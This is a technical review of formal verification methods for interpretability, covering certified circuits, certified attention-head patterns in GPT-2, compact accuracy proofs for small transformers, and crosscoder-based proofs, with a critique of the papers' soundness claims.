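Both guarantees have trivial cases. The full network is always a faithful circuit, because nothing is left to patch. Since f never exceeds 0.1, even the empty circuit, which always outputs 0, is input-robust everywhere with δ = 0.1. If the patching region contains only the input x, the patched activations equal the real ones and every circuit passes. A faithfulness certificate is therefore informative only when reported with the circuit's size, the tolerance and the region. Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results one run in which the empty circuit passed.

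The same problem arises when researchers explain a prediction by input features instead of circuits. The full input is always sufficient to determine the prediction (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that if one set of features must be sufficient for every possible input, the explanation often has to include nearly all features. The paper studies a weaker requirement, that the features determine the prediction with high probability.

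### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues illustrate what "small" can mean with a network of six components. Each computes one bit from two input bits, x₁ and x₂:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

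- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it can't do without. The full network qualifies, because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if any single component is missing. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own.
- A subset-minimal circuit fails if any group of components is missing. The circuit {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂.
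- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit there is, in this case {v₁}.

The last two circuits share no components, so even a proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal does not rule out that the network has another way of computing the same thing.

The main algorithm starts from the full network and goes through the components once, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. The result is subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not.

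Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that must satisfy input and patching robustness at once, if the patching region contains the input region. Their proof also requires that any activations that can occur separately can also occur together. A plain feedforward network with several layers can't meet this requirement unless its later layers are constant, because the first layer's activations determine the second's. The circuits they find in such networks may well still be subset-minimal, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The faithfulness certificates don't depend on this requirement.

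Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. Refaeli and colleagues note that the corresponding problem with input features requires exponentially many verification queries in the worst case, under standard assumptions. Hadad and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the circuit's size. They look for groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the smallest set with a member from every group can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. Some circuits from the main algorithm matched this bound.

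### Checking a circuit with an ordinary verifier

Faithfulness compares two networks, but a verifier normally analyses one, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into one. Both copies receive the same input, and in the second copy constants replace everything outside the circuit. The joint network outputs both sets of logits, and the verifier checks whether the two logits for the correct class can differ by more than δ. This is an ordinary verification problem, which α,β-CROWN can try to solve with branch and bound.

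For patching robustness, the circuit copy receives the fixed input x, and the full copy receives any input z from the region. The full copy then passes its activations to the parts of the circuit copy that lie outside the circuit.

The tests covered four small vision networks, with a search for 100 circuits in each. The circuits consist of neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and TaxiNet is a network for steering a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The comparison method runs the same algorithm but checks faithfulness only on sampled images. In the table, "robust" means the verifier confirmed the sampled circuit over the whole region.

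| Network | Parts | Radius | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampling method took less than half a second per circuit on average, but most of its circuits fail somewhere in the region. The certified circuits are on average only one to three parts larger than the sampled ones. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the certified circuits leave out more than half of the network, so their certificates are informative.

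The certificates become less informative as the region grows. On MNIST at a radius of 0.05, the certified circuits contain 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and none of the sampled circuits is robust. In TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 increases the circuit size to 7.9 of 8 filters, which is nearly the full network.

The tolerance also matters. For the three classifiers, the table's certificates cover only the logit of the correct class, which may drift by 2 units (5 for GTSRB), so the circuit could still prefer a different class. The MNIST circuits grew to 28.1 neurons when Hadad and colleagues required all ten logits to stay within 4 units, but 12.0 neurons were enough when they required the predicted class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. The last requirement is closest to what people usually mean when they say a circuit explains a prediction, though it ignores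 the other eight classes.

Results for patching robustness were mixed. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 0.1, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters, so they explain very little. Each took 90 minutes to compute. On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, fewer than the 20.0 from zero patching and the 19.2 from mean patching. The certified circuits only have to withstand activations from nearly identical images, which disturb the network less than zeros do. Halving the radius reduced the circuits to 11.3 neurons, which is consistent with the trivial case where the region shrinks to a point.

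Verification also timed out on some queries. The shares for sampled circuits exclude these cases, which were at most 5% for input robustness but 31% for patching robustness on CIFAR-10. A timeout during the search can't make a certificate false, but it can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The method repeats the search on copies of the dataset with random examples deleted, and abstains on components for which the result is not stable. This rules out a circuit that depends on just a few examples, but doesn't by itself show that the circuit agrees with the model.

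### Certified attention patterns

None of the networks in Hadad and colleagues' tests has attention heads. Researchers usually describe a head by where it attends, for example "to the earlier copy of the current word", and base the description on attention weights for individual prompts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to prove that such a pattern holds for all token vectors within a small distance of a prompt's. They certify three properties:

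- The token with the highest attention weight stays the same.
- The total weight on some chosen tokens, the attention mass, stays above a threshold.
- The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention, stays within a narrow range.

Their starting point is an interval for each weight. Suppose that for three tokens these are

s₁ between 0.5 and 0.7, s₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, s₃ between 0.2 and 0.4.

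A proof that token 1 always has the highest weight must show that s₂ − s₁ is always negative. With the intervals alone, s₁ and s₂ could both be 0.5, so the difference could be 0 and the certificate fails. But attention weights sum to 1, and the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The difference is then −0.2, and the certificate succeeds.

This example allows only one attention pattern, but the method also works when several are possible. With intervals of 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, the lower limits add up to 0.85. The weights must sum to 1, so 0.15 is left to distribute. In the worst case token 2 gets all of it and reaches 0.35, still 0.1 below token 1. Without the sum constraint, token 2 could reach 0.5 and the certificate would fail. The constraint also improves the bound on attention mass. Token 3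 gets at most 0.3, so tokens 1 and 2 together get at least 0.7, while their lower limits add up to only 0.65.

Loose bounds on entropy can be vacuous. In the second layer of a small model with four tokens, plain interval propagation gave an entropy range of width 1.386, which is ln 4, the widest possible. Zhang and colleagues' method gave a width of 0.011.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Softmax preserves order, so the first property can be proved without the attention weights, by showing that the token with the highest attention score keeps the highest score. But the scores are products of queries and keys, which intervals and linear relaxations bound poorly.

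A polynomial zonotope can represent these products exactly. It extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing products and powers of the variables ε, which lie between −1 and 1. If a query and a key both equal ε, their product is ε², which lies between 0 and 1, whereas interval arithmetic would give −1 to 1. The constrained version that Zhang and colleagues use also includes equations that the variables must satisfy, such as the attention weights summing to 1.

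If there is no normalization before the attention layer, the difference between two scores is exactly quadratic in the ε's. Suppose a rival token's score minus the top token's score is

−1 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.3ε₁² + 0.2ε₁ε₂.

Setting each term to its maximum gives −1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.3. Because this is negative, the rival can't overtake. GPT-2 normalizes before attention, so the method adds a bound on the error this causes.

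Polynomial zonotopes represent how the scores vary together, which the softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ignores. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) carries the variables the scores share through the softmax, with a proved bound on the error. The computed difference between two softmax weights therefore still reflects that one falls as the other rises.

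### The duplicate-token heads of GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied the first certificate to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 0.1 and 0.10. Wang and colleagues had classified these in 2023 as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tried to certify which token the heads attend to most from the second occurrence. The radius is the largest change allowed to each entry of the token vectors.

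| Head | Pattern on the unchanged prompts | Certified, radius 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Inspecting single inputs already distinguishes head 0.1 from head 0.10, because head 0.1 shows the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60 unchanged prompts. The paper therefore goes too far in describing the 98-point gap as invisible to such inspection. The certificates do add that head 0.10's top token is stable around every prompt at the smallest radius.

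The evidence for head 0.1 is less direct, because a certificate may be missing only because the bound is too loose. The bound probably isn't very loose here. On a separate set of 480 queries in the same layer, the method certified 70.2% at a radius of 0.001, and 72.7% withstood a strong attack. Most of head 0.1's failures are therefore likely to be real, but only an attack on those prompts could prove it.

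A combined certificate for several heads holds only when every head's certificate holds. The pair of duplicate-token heads passes this test on one of 60 prompts at the smallest radius. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which Wang and colleagues did not put in this class, pass together on all 60, even at a radius of 0.001. A head can evidently have a very stable pattern without being a duplicate-token head.

### What the certified regions contain

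The radii are much smaller than the distances between words. In BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers, the vectors for the two closest tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in at least one entry. The radii that Zhang and colleagues use for this model, 0.001 to 0.002, are 3–7% of that difference and 1–2% of the typical distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison for GPT-2, where the two heads split at 0.0005. The certificates do rule out an effect from small continuous changes to the vectors, which matters if an attacker can alter them directly but not if the attacker can only enter text.

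Their answer is a region built from paraphrases. They take five paraphrases of equal length, with token vectors x₁ to x₅ at a given position and average m, and form the set

m + α₁(x₁ − m) + … + α₅(x₅ − m), with every α between −1 and 1.

Setting one α to 1 and the rest to 0 gives one of the paraphrases, so the set contains all five. It also contains every point between them, and it can be up to 3,500 times as wide as the small balls.

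Zhang and colleagues tried three such sets on the first layer of BERT-tiny. With a ball of radius 0.002, both heads passed every certificate, so the result did not distinguish them. With the paraphrase sets, the top-token certificate held for 43–57% of the queries in one head and 0–57% in the other, depending on the set. This is more informative, because the region contains real sentences and the certificate can fail. But checking five sentences only requires running the model five times. The proof also covers the space between and around them, which helps with new wording only if some unseen paraphrase falls inside, as in Casadio and colleagues' boxes. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any does.

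### How far the deeper results are proofs

To extend to later layers, the method has to enclose everything the earlier layers can output. It replaces those layers with their linear approximation at the original input and adds an error term. A correct error term requires the largest change in slope anywhere in the region. Nobody can compute that efficiently for a transformer, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest change across 30 sampled points and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

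The largest of 30 samples may be far below the true maximum. If all 30 miss the steep part, as can happen in the two-neuron network, the estimate can be 0, and doubling it doesn't help. When the estimate was multiplied by 1.5, attacks refuted two of the certificates for GPT-2's next token. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2, and their attacks found no counterexample to an output certificate in 450 tests on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. These tests are decent evidence that the estimate is usually large enough, but they don't prove it.

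They also use Lipschitz constants to prove an upper limit on the error, and argue that its existence preserves soundness because the sampled estimate is always smaller. That doesn't follow, because an estimate below the upper limit can also be below the true error. On a four-layer toy model, the proved limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. In one case the limit was 249 and the estimate was 0.22, so using the limit instead of the estimate would leave hardly anything to certify.

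The table shows top-token results for GPT-2 Small at a radius of 0.001. The third layer was tested on a single prompt.

| Layer | Certified | Withstood attack | Interval bounds | Error from earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | none |
| Second | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | sampled |
| Third | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | sampled |

The duplicate-token result belongs to the first layer, so it doesn't depend on sampling.

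Some of the first-layer results have another problem. A certified query must withstand every attack, so the certified share can never exceed the share that withstands attack. But for attention mass in GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues report that 95.4% of queries are certified and 89.0% withstand attack at a radius of 0.001. At 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. If both figures refer to the same property, attacks at 0.005 refuted the certificates of at least 40% of the queries. The paper presents the higher certified share as a strength and elsewhere states that no attack contradicted a certificate. Either the certificates or the comparison must contain an error, and the attention-mass results should not count as proved until someone finds it.

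### Stable attention and the model's output

Even a valid certificate about attention weights does not establish how the network's output will change. The value vectors that the head averages can change while the weights stay the same, and the rest of the network may not use the head's output. A head whose scores depend only on token positions would satisfy these certificates for any change to the words, whether or not the head is useful.

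An attention head can be certified stable on more queries and still matter less to the model's accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues' own pruning experiment shows. They trained a model with 1,218 parameters to find a marked token and compared two of its heads. At a radius of 0.02, the top-token certificate held for 97% of the queries in one head and 72% in the other. Removing either head left accuracy on unchanged inputs at 100%. Under attack, the model still got every input right without the more stable head, but its accuracy fell to 90% without the less stable one. The task requires attention that follows the marked token, so a head that hardly reacts to its input contributes little.

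Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the more stable head and 78.5% after removing the head with the smaller gradient. The two rules chose different heads in only eight runs. In this model, a high certified share was therefore a sign that a head mattered less. In a head that has to keep attending to the same word, a high share could be a sign that the head matters more, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the certificate alone.

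## Compact proofs of accuracy from reverse-engineered models

Even a valid certificate for one attention head does not establish how often the whole model is right. Gross and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the whole model's accuracy, using an explanation of its parts to keep the proof short.

### A proof and its length

Their theorem has the average-case form, with accuracy as the score and all inputs equally likely. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain formula never overestimates the accuracy, and a computation that evaluates the formula on the trained weights to get the bound b. The argument is much shorter than the list of weights, so the whole proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

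In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross explained to Filan (2025) that the length of a proof means the time it takes to check the proof, not the time it takes to find one. Months spent studying a model therefore don't make the proof longer.

Two proofs are always available. One requires no computation and gives the bound b = 0, and the other runs the model on every input and gives the exact accuracy. Between these extremes, running the model on half the inputs and counting the correct answers can prove an accuracy of up to 50%. A compact proof has to give a better bound than such partial testing does with the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues hypothesize that this requires understanding how the model works.

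Researchers usually test an explanation of a model by replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues therefore set the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. If the model is still right, it is also right with the real values. Suppose an explanation of the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) ignores the second neuron. Pessimal ablation lets that neuron's activation be anything from 0 to 0.9, so the proved output range is −0.9 to 1, the same as the interval bound.

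### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head, a width of 32, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Each trained on less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

All the models work in much the same way:

- The head attends more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.
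- The head copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's own logit by about 22 more than it raises a typical other logit. This copying fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, in about 0.01% of sequences.
- Other parts contribute little. Removing the effect of position on the attention scores leaves accuracy at 99.93%. The direct path, which goes from the last number straight to the logits, has only a small effect.

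This explanation also shows which sequences are hard. If the numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets an attention weight of 3.4/6.4, or 53%, and the three 49s share the other 47%. Using the average values above, the logit for 50 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 49, so the parts that usually contribute little could change the answer. If the numbers are 50, 10, 10 and 10, almost all the attention goes to 50.

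### From four free numbers to three

The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of these three numbers.

This works because of how attention combines its inputs. Take a sequence and one wrong answer. The model avoids this answer if its logit minus the right answer's logit is negative. The direct path contributes some amount c to this difference, and attention contributes a weighted average of amounts vᵢ, one for each number in the sequence. With attention scores aᵢ, the condition is

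c + (Σ e^{aᵢ} vᵢ) / (Σ e^{aᵢ}) < 0.

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ e^{aᵢ} (vᵢ + c) < 0.

This is a sum with one term per number. Suppose the sequence is 5, 20, 63, 40. The largest number is 63 and the last is 40, which leaves 5 and 20. One of these two numbers has the larger term, and replacing the other number with that one can only increase the sum. So if the model avoids the wrong answer on both 5, 5, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40, it also avoids it on the original sequence. The order of the numbers also has a slight effect, so the proof assumes the worst order.

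This is called the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with the true 99.92%. Some of the gap comes from sequences that the model gets right even though it fails on one of their simplified versions.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers. They estimate that a brute-force proof would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and showed that accuracy is at least 88.4%. This bound is informative because no one could have checked more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences one at a time.

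### Cheaper proofs

A proof with fewer than 64³ steps can't consider every combination of three numbers, so Gross and colleagues treat all sufficiently small numbers alike. For each pair of largest and last number, they choose a gap g and assume the worst case for all numbers at least g below the largest. They count the model as wrong on any sequence that contains a number closer than g to the largest.

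If the gap g were the same for every pair, the proof could cover only about (65 − g)⁴ of the 64⁴ sequences, which is 94% for a gap of 2, 72% for a gap of 6 and 67% for a gap of 7. The best sub-cubic proof has an average bound of 70.2%, about what a proof would reach if every pair had a gap of 6 or 7.

Another saving uses the mean+diff trick. Suppose we want the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). In the model, x might be the last number, z the largest number and y a wrong answer, with f and g the contributions to the right answer's lead over y. Trying all combinations of x, y and z takes too long, so we can only look at f and g separately. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

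| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f, x = 2 | 12 | 1 |
| g, z = 1 | −10 | 0 |
| g, z = 2 | −9 | 1 |

The true minimum is 0, at both y = 1 and y = 2. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives 0 − 10 = −10. This bound is far too low because it takes f at y = 2 and g at y = 1, just as interval bounds on the two-neuron network let x take two different values at once.

But f depends mostly on y and only slightly on x. We can therefore average f over x, which gives 11 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2, and add these averages to g:

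- The lowest value of g plus the average of f is now 0.5, at y = 2 and z = 1.
- The lowest value of f minus its average is −1, at x = 1 and y = 1.

The sum is −0.5, a valid lower bound close to the true value of 0. With 64 values for each variable, the trick requires checking two tables of 4,096 entries each instead of 262,144 combinations. If f varied a lot with x, the trick could make the bound worse, so it helps only when the explanation of the model is right about what varies.

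The proofs that need the least computation also avoid multiplying some of the model's matrices together. The table of attention scores for each pair of numbers is a product of four matrices and is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13. One can therefore compute the rank-one part exactly and bound the rest. A similar shortcut works for the direct path.

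| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, bounding the rest by singular values | 2^21 | 0.0003% |
| Low-rank attention scores, without multiplying the remainders | 2^21 | 31.6% |

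The figure for brute force seems too high. It comes to 8 million operations per sequence, but a model with 8,300 weights needs fewer than 100,000. Even if brute force takes only 2^40 operations, the cubic proof takes about 30,000 times fewer.

A bound of 0.0003% means the proof covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the ones that repeat a single number with a value of about 7 or higher, such as 30, 30, 30, 30, where attention makes no difference and copying works. Running the model on those 57 sequences would take about as many operations as the proof, so the explanation offers no advantage over brute force.

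### How much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding of a model a proof contains by its unexplained dimensionality. This is how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct.

Brute force assumes nothing about the model's structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the logits come from a direct path and an attention head. It needs about 2^14 numbers, which fill three 64 × 64 tables (for the attention scores, the copying and the direct path) and a few small tables for position. The sub-cubic proofs need 2^12 or 2^13 numbers.

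Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained, but this count measures how much structure a proof assumes, not how closely the model matches that structure. The count is 2^13 both for the sub-cubic proof with a 70.2% accuracy bound and for the one with a 0.0003% bound.

Comparing models under the same proof strategy also suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. Describing the attention-score table as rank one is more accurate when the ratio of its first singular value to its second is higher. For one group of strategies, this ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bound. But the effect is small, since models with a ratio one standard deviation higher had bounds about 2.6 percentage points higher.

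Across different strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding of the model give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter explanation usually leaves out more detail, and the proof must assume the worst case for whatever is missing.

### How small errors compound

Removing the large, regular components of the four matrices behind the attention scores leaves what looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues call it structureless noise, because nobody knows a short description of it. It hardly affects the model, but a proof has to show that.

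In one of the models, the noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is too weak to make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one. Finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying the four matrices and examining the product. The table compares it with bounds from other methods. The last column divides each bound by 7 to give the largest gap between two numbers that noise of that size could cancel.

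| Method | Largest effect of the noise | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, after removing more structure | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, applied repeatedly | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is quick to compute, but the resulting bound is nearly 1,500 times the true value. The bound is vacuous because it is equivalent to a gap of 390, and no two numbers in the task are more than 63 apart. The proof therefore could not rule out that noise determines where the head attends.

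Applying row differences repeatedly is almost as cheap and much better. For a vector a and a matrix B, the entries of the product aB differ from each other by at most

Σ |aₖ| · (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B).

The formula ignores the signs of a's entries, so it ignores cancellations. If a = (1, −1) and both rows of B are (5, 0), the product aB is (0, 0), but the bound is 10. With four matrices, the method ignores cancellations at each multiplication.

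By the formula above, a proof with a bound equivalent to a gap of 14 could cover at most 40% of sequences. This agrees fairly well with the average bound of 31.6% for the proofs that use this method.

The worst case is so far from the actual one because each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, and each term multiplies one entry from each matrix. If every matrix entry were randomly 1 or −1, the sum would typically have a size of about √32,768 ≈ 181, but it reaches 32,768 if all the terms have the same sign. A proof that uses only the sizes of the matrix entries has to allow for this worst case.

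Filan asks why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices, since that takes much less compute than running the model on every input. Gross agrees that this is feasible even in large models. The problem is the nonlinear layers between the matrices, because considering all the ways they might respond soon takes as much compute as running the model on every input.

Gross sees noise as the biggest obstacle to compact proofs about larger models. Training the network a little more might shrink the noise, but only if that noise has no use anywhere in the network. Some of what looks like noise in one computation is useful in another, so training can't remove it. For example, random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, which lets a model store many features with little interference. But proving that a particular set of vectors has this property means checking every pair,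 and Gross says that a much faster method would require solving open problems in computer science. It might be easier to rearrange the network so that its vectors follow a pattern already known to have the property.

### Modular addition and group operations

The models that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that have an MLP and add two numbers modulo p, as a clock adds hours modulo 12.

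Gross describes the mechanism to Filan in terms of an integral. An idealized version shows how this works. The network places the numbers around a circle. Let a and b be the angles of the two inputs and c the angle of a possible answer. A neuron with phase φ receives

cos(a + φ) + cos(b + φ) = 2 cos((a − b)/2) · cos((a + b)/2 + φ).

It applies ReLU and multiplies the result by cos(c + 2φ) to get its contribution to the answer's logit. With infinitely many neurons whose phases cover the circle evenly, the total becomes an integral over φ, which equals

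(4/3) · |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c).

This is largest when c = a + b, the correct answer, unless the middle factor is 0. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of boxes under the curve, one for each neuron. The proof bounds the error of that approximation.

The symmetry of the circle keeps the proof short. Changing the answer c has the same effect as shifting every neuron's phase, which leaves the integral essentially unchanged when the phases are evenly spaced, so the proof doesn't have to check each answer separately. It mainly has to show that the factor in front of cos(a + b − c) is positive, and this argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the neurons use.

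Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two elements of a group. For example, given two ways of reordering a row of cups, the network outputs the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. As with modular addition, the proof has two parts. The first uses the symmetry of the group to show that a network with idealized weights always gives the right answer. The second bounds the difference between the idealized weights and the trained ones.

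*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that both studies obtained non-vacuous bounds. In the work on groups, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. This supports the link between proofs and understanding better than the comparison of singular values does, because here the explanation changed and not just the model.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

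For all of these tasks, researchers had to work out the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to generate proofs automatically.

A crosscoder describes the activations of all layers at once. For each token, it assigns every feature a strength, usually 0, and a matrix for each layer turns these strengths into an approximation of that layer's activations. The paper uses a crosscoder trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. It has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token. Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "the comma after 'Once upon a time'".

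The proof bounds the loss on a fixed set of texts. It first computes what the loss would be if the crosscoder's approximation of the last layer were exact, and then bounds the error in that approximation. Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between the true activations at layer l and the crosscoder's version of them. If layer l has a Lipschitz constant of at most Kₗ, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

The first term covers the error from the previous layer, which layer l can amplify by a factor of up to Kₗ. The second term, τₗ, is the transition error, which is the distance between the crosscoder's version of layer l and what the real layer l outputs when given the crosscoder's version of layer l − 1.

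The bound from this recursion can grow quickly. If the starting error and all the transition errors are 0.1, and every layer has K = 3, the bound is 0.4 after one layer, 12.1 after four and 984 after eight. It grows because the recursion again multiplies the layers' Lipschitz bounds, and it also adds a new error at each layer.

Computing τₗ separately for every token would take almost as much compute as running the model, so the proof treats each feature separately and adds the results. This would be exact if features never interacted, but they do in an MLP layer, because several features can contribute to the same neuron's input and ReLU is nonlinear.

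To bound this effect, the method picks the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to its input, and treats the others as errors. Suppose the dominant feature contributes 2 and two others contribute 0.3 and −0.5. The true activation is ReLU(1.8) = 1.8, and the dominant feature alone gives 2, so the error is 0.2. The proved bound is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only 30% of the total size of the contributions on average, so the bound is very loose.

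Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. At a share of 92%, the reconstruction error was 25% higher. For the second MLP layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without one.

Not every network allows this. In a network trained on modular addition, forcing the share above 60% broke the reconstruction. Each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine to represent an angle, so a single feature is not enough.

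The paper describes its bounds as non-vacuous within a single MLP layer and vacuous for the full model, but it doesn't prove a number for the model's loss in either case. For the single layer, the evidence is the dominant feature's share of the contributions, which shows that the interaction error is limited but not how that error affects the output. The proof for the full model is incomplete because it doesn't yet cover attention and layer normalization. The paper reports that only a few pairs of features interact strongly in the attention scores it examined, which may help extend the proof to attention.

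With all its features in use, the crosscoder preserved more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. Even a complete proof couldn't give a tight bound for a layer when the explanation misses most of what the layer does. Gross expects the full bound to be vacuous unless there are nearly as many features as data points, in which case the proof would no longer be compact.

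The guarantee would also be narrower than the one for finding the largest of four numbers, because it would cover only the listed texts. Anyone can find the exact loss on those texts by running the model, so the proof's benefit is that checking it takes less computation than running the model, and perhaps that it shows why the loss is low.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations. Accuracy bounds alone would hardly justify the effort, since random sampling estimates accuracy more precisely with much less work.

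This kind of grade would be most useful if AI systems produced the explanations. OpenAI had a language model label the neurons of another, and it is hard to tell how far to trust such labels. A proof is easier to grade, since one can check that it is valid, count its operations and compare its bound with the true accuracy. An explanation that merely sounds plausible can't produce a short proof with a tight bound.

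Filan objects that average accuracy is the wrong target if the worry is a rare catastrophe. Gross replies that the proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each and then combine the cases, so one can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the argument. This is true, but the bound may become much worse, as Gross acknowledges. The cubic proof leaves almost 5% of sequences uncovered on average, and it guarantees no accuracy above 0 if an adversary chooses only among those.

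Another objection is that these proofs cover toy tasks, such as multiplying group elements, that nobody is worried about. Gross expects some lessons to carry over. One is that researchers should concentrate on MLPs, which turned out to be the hardest part to compress. Gross also thinks the symmetries in these tasks are examples of a more general pattern, in which a network ignores some differences and treats many inputs alike. A language model might treat synonyms this way, and a proof could then handle them as one case. This is still only a hope, since language has nothing as regular as the circle in modular addition.

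Filan, who managed Wu's research during the project, also recalls that much of the work was tedious error bounds that seemed to offer little insight. Gross responds that one has to explain both how an idealized network computes the answer and why the trained network behaves like it. The second explanation is tedious but reusable, like the statistical tests at the end of an experiment. The error bounds from the first study worked unchanged for modular addition and for groups.

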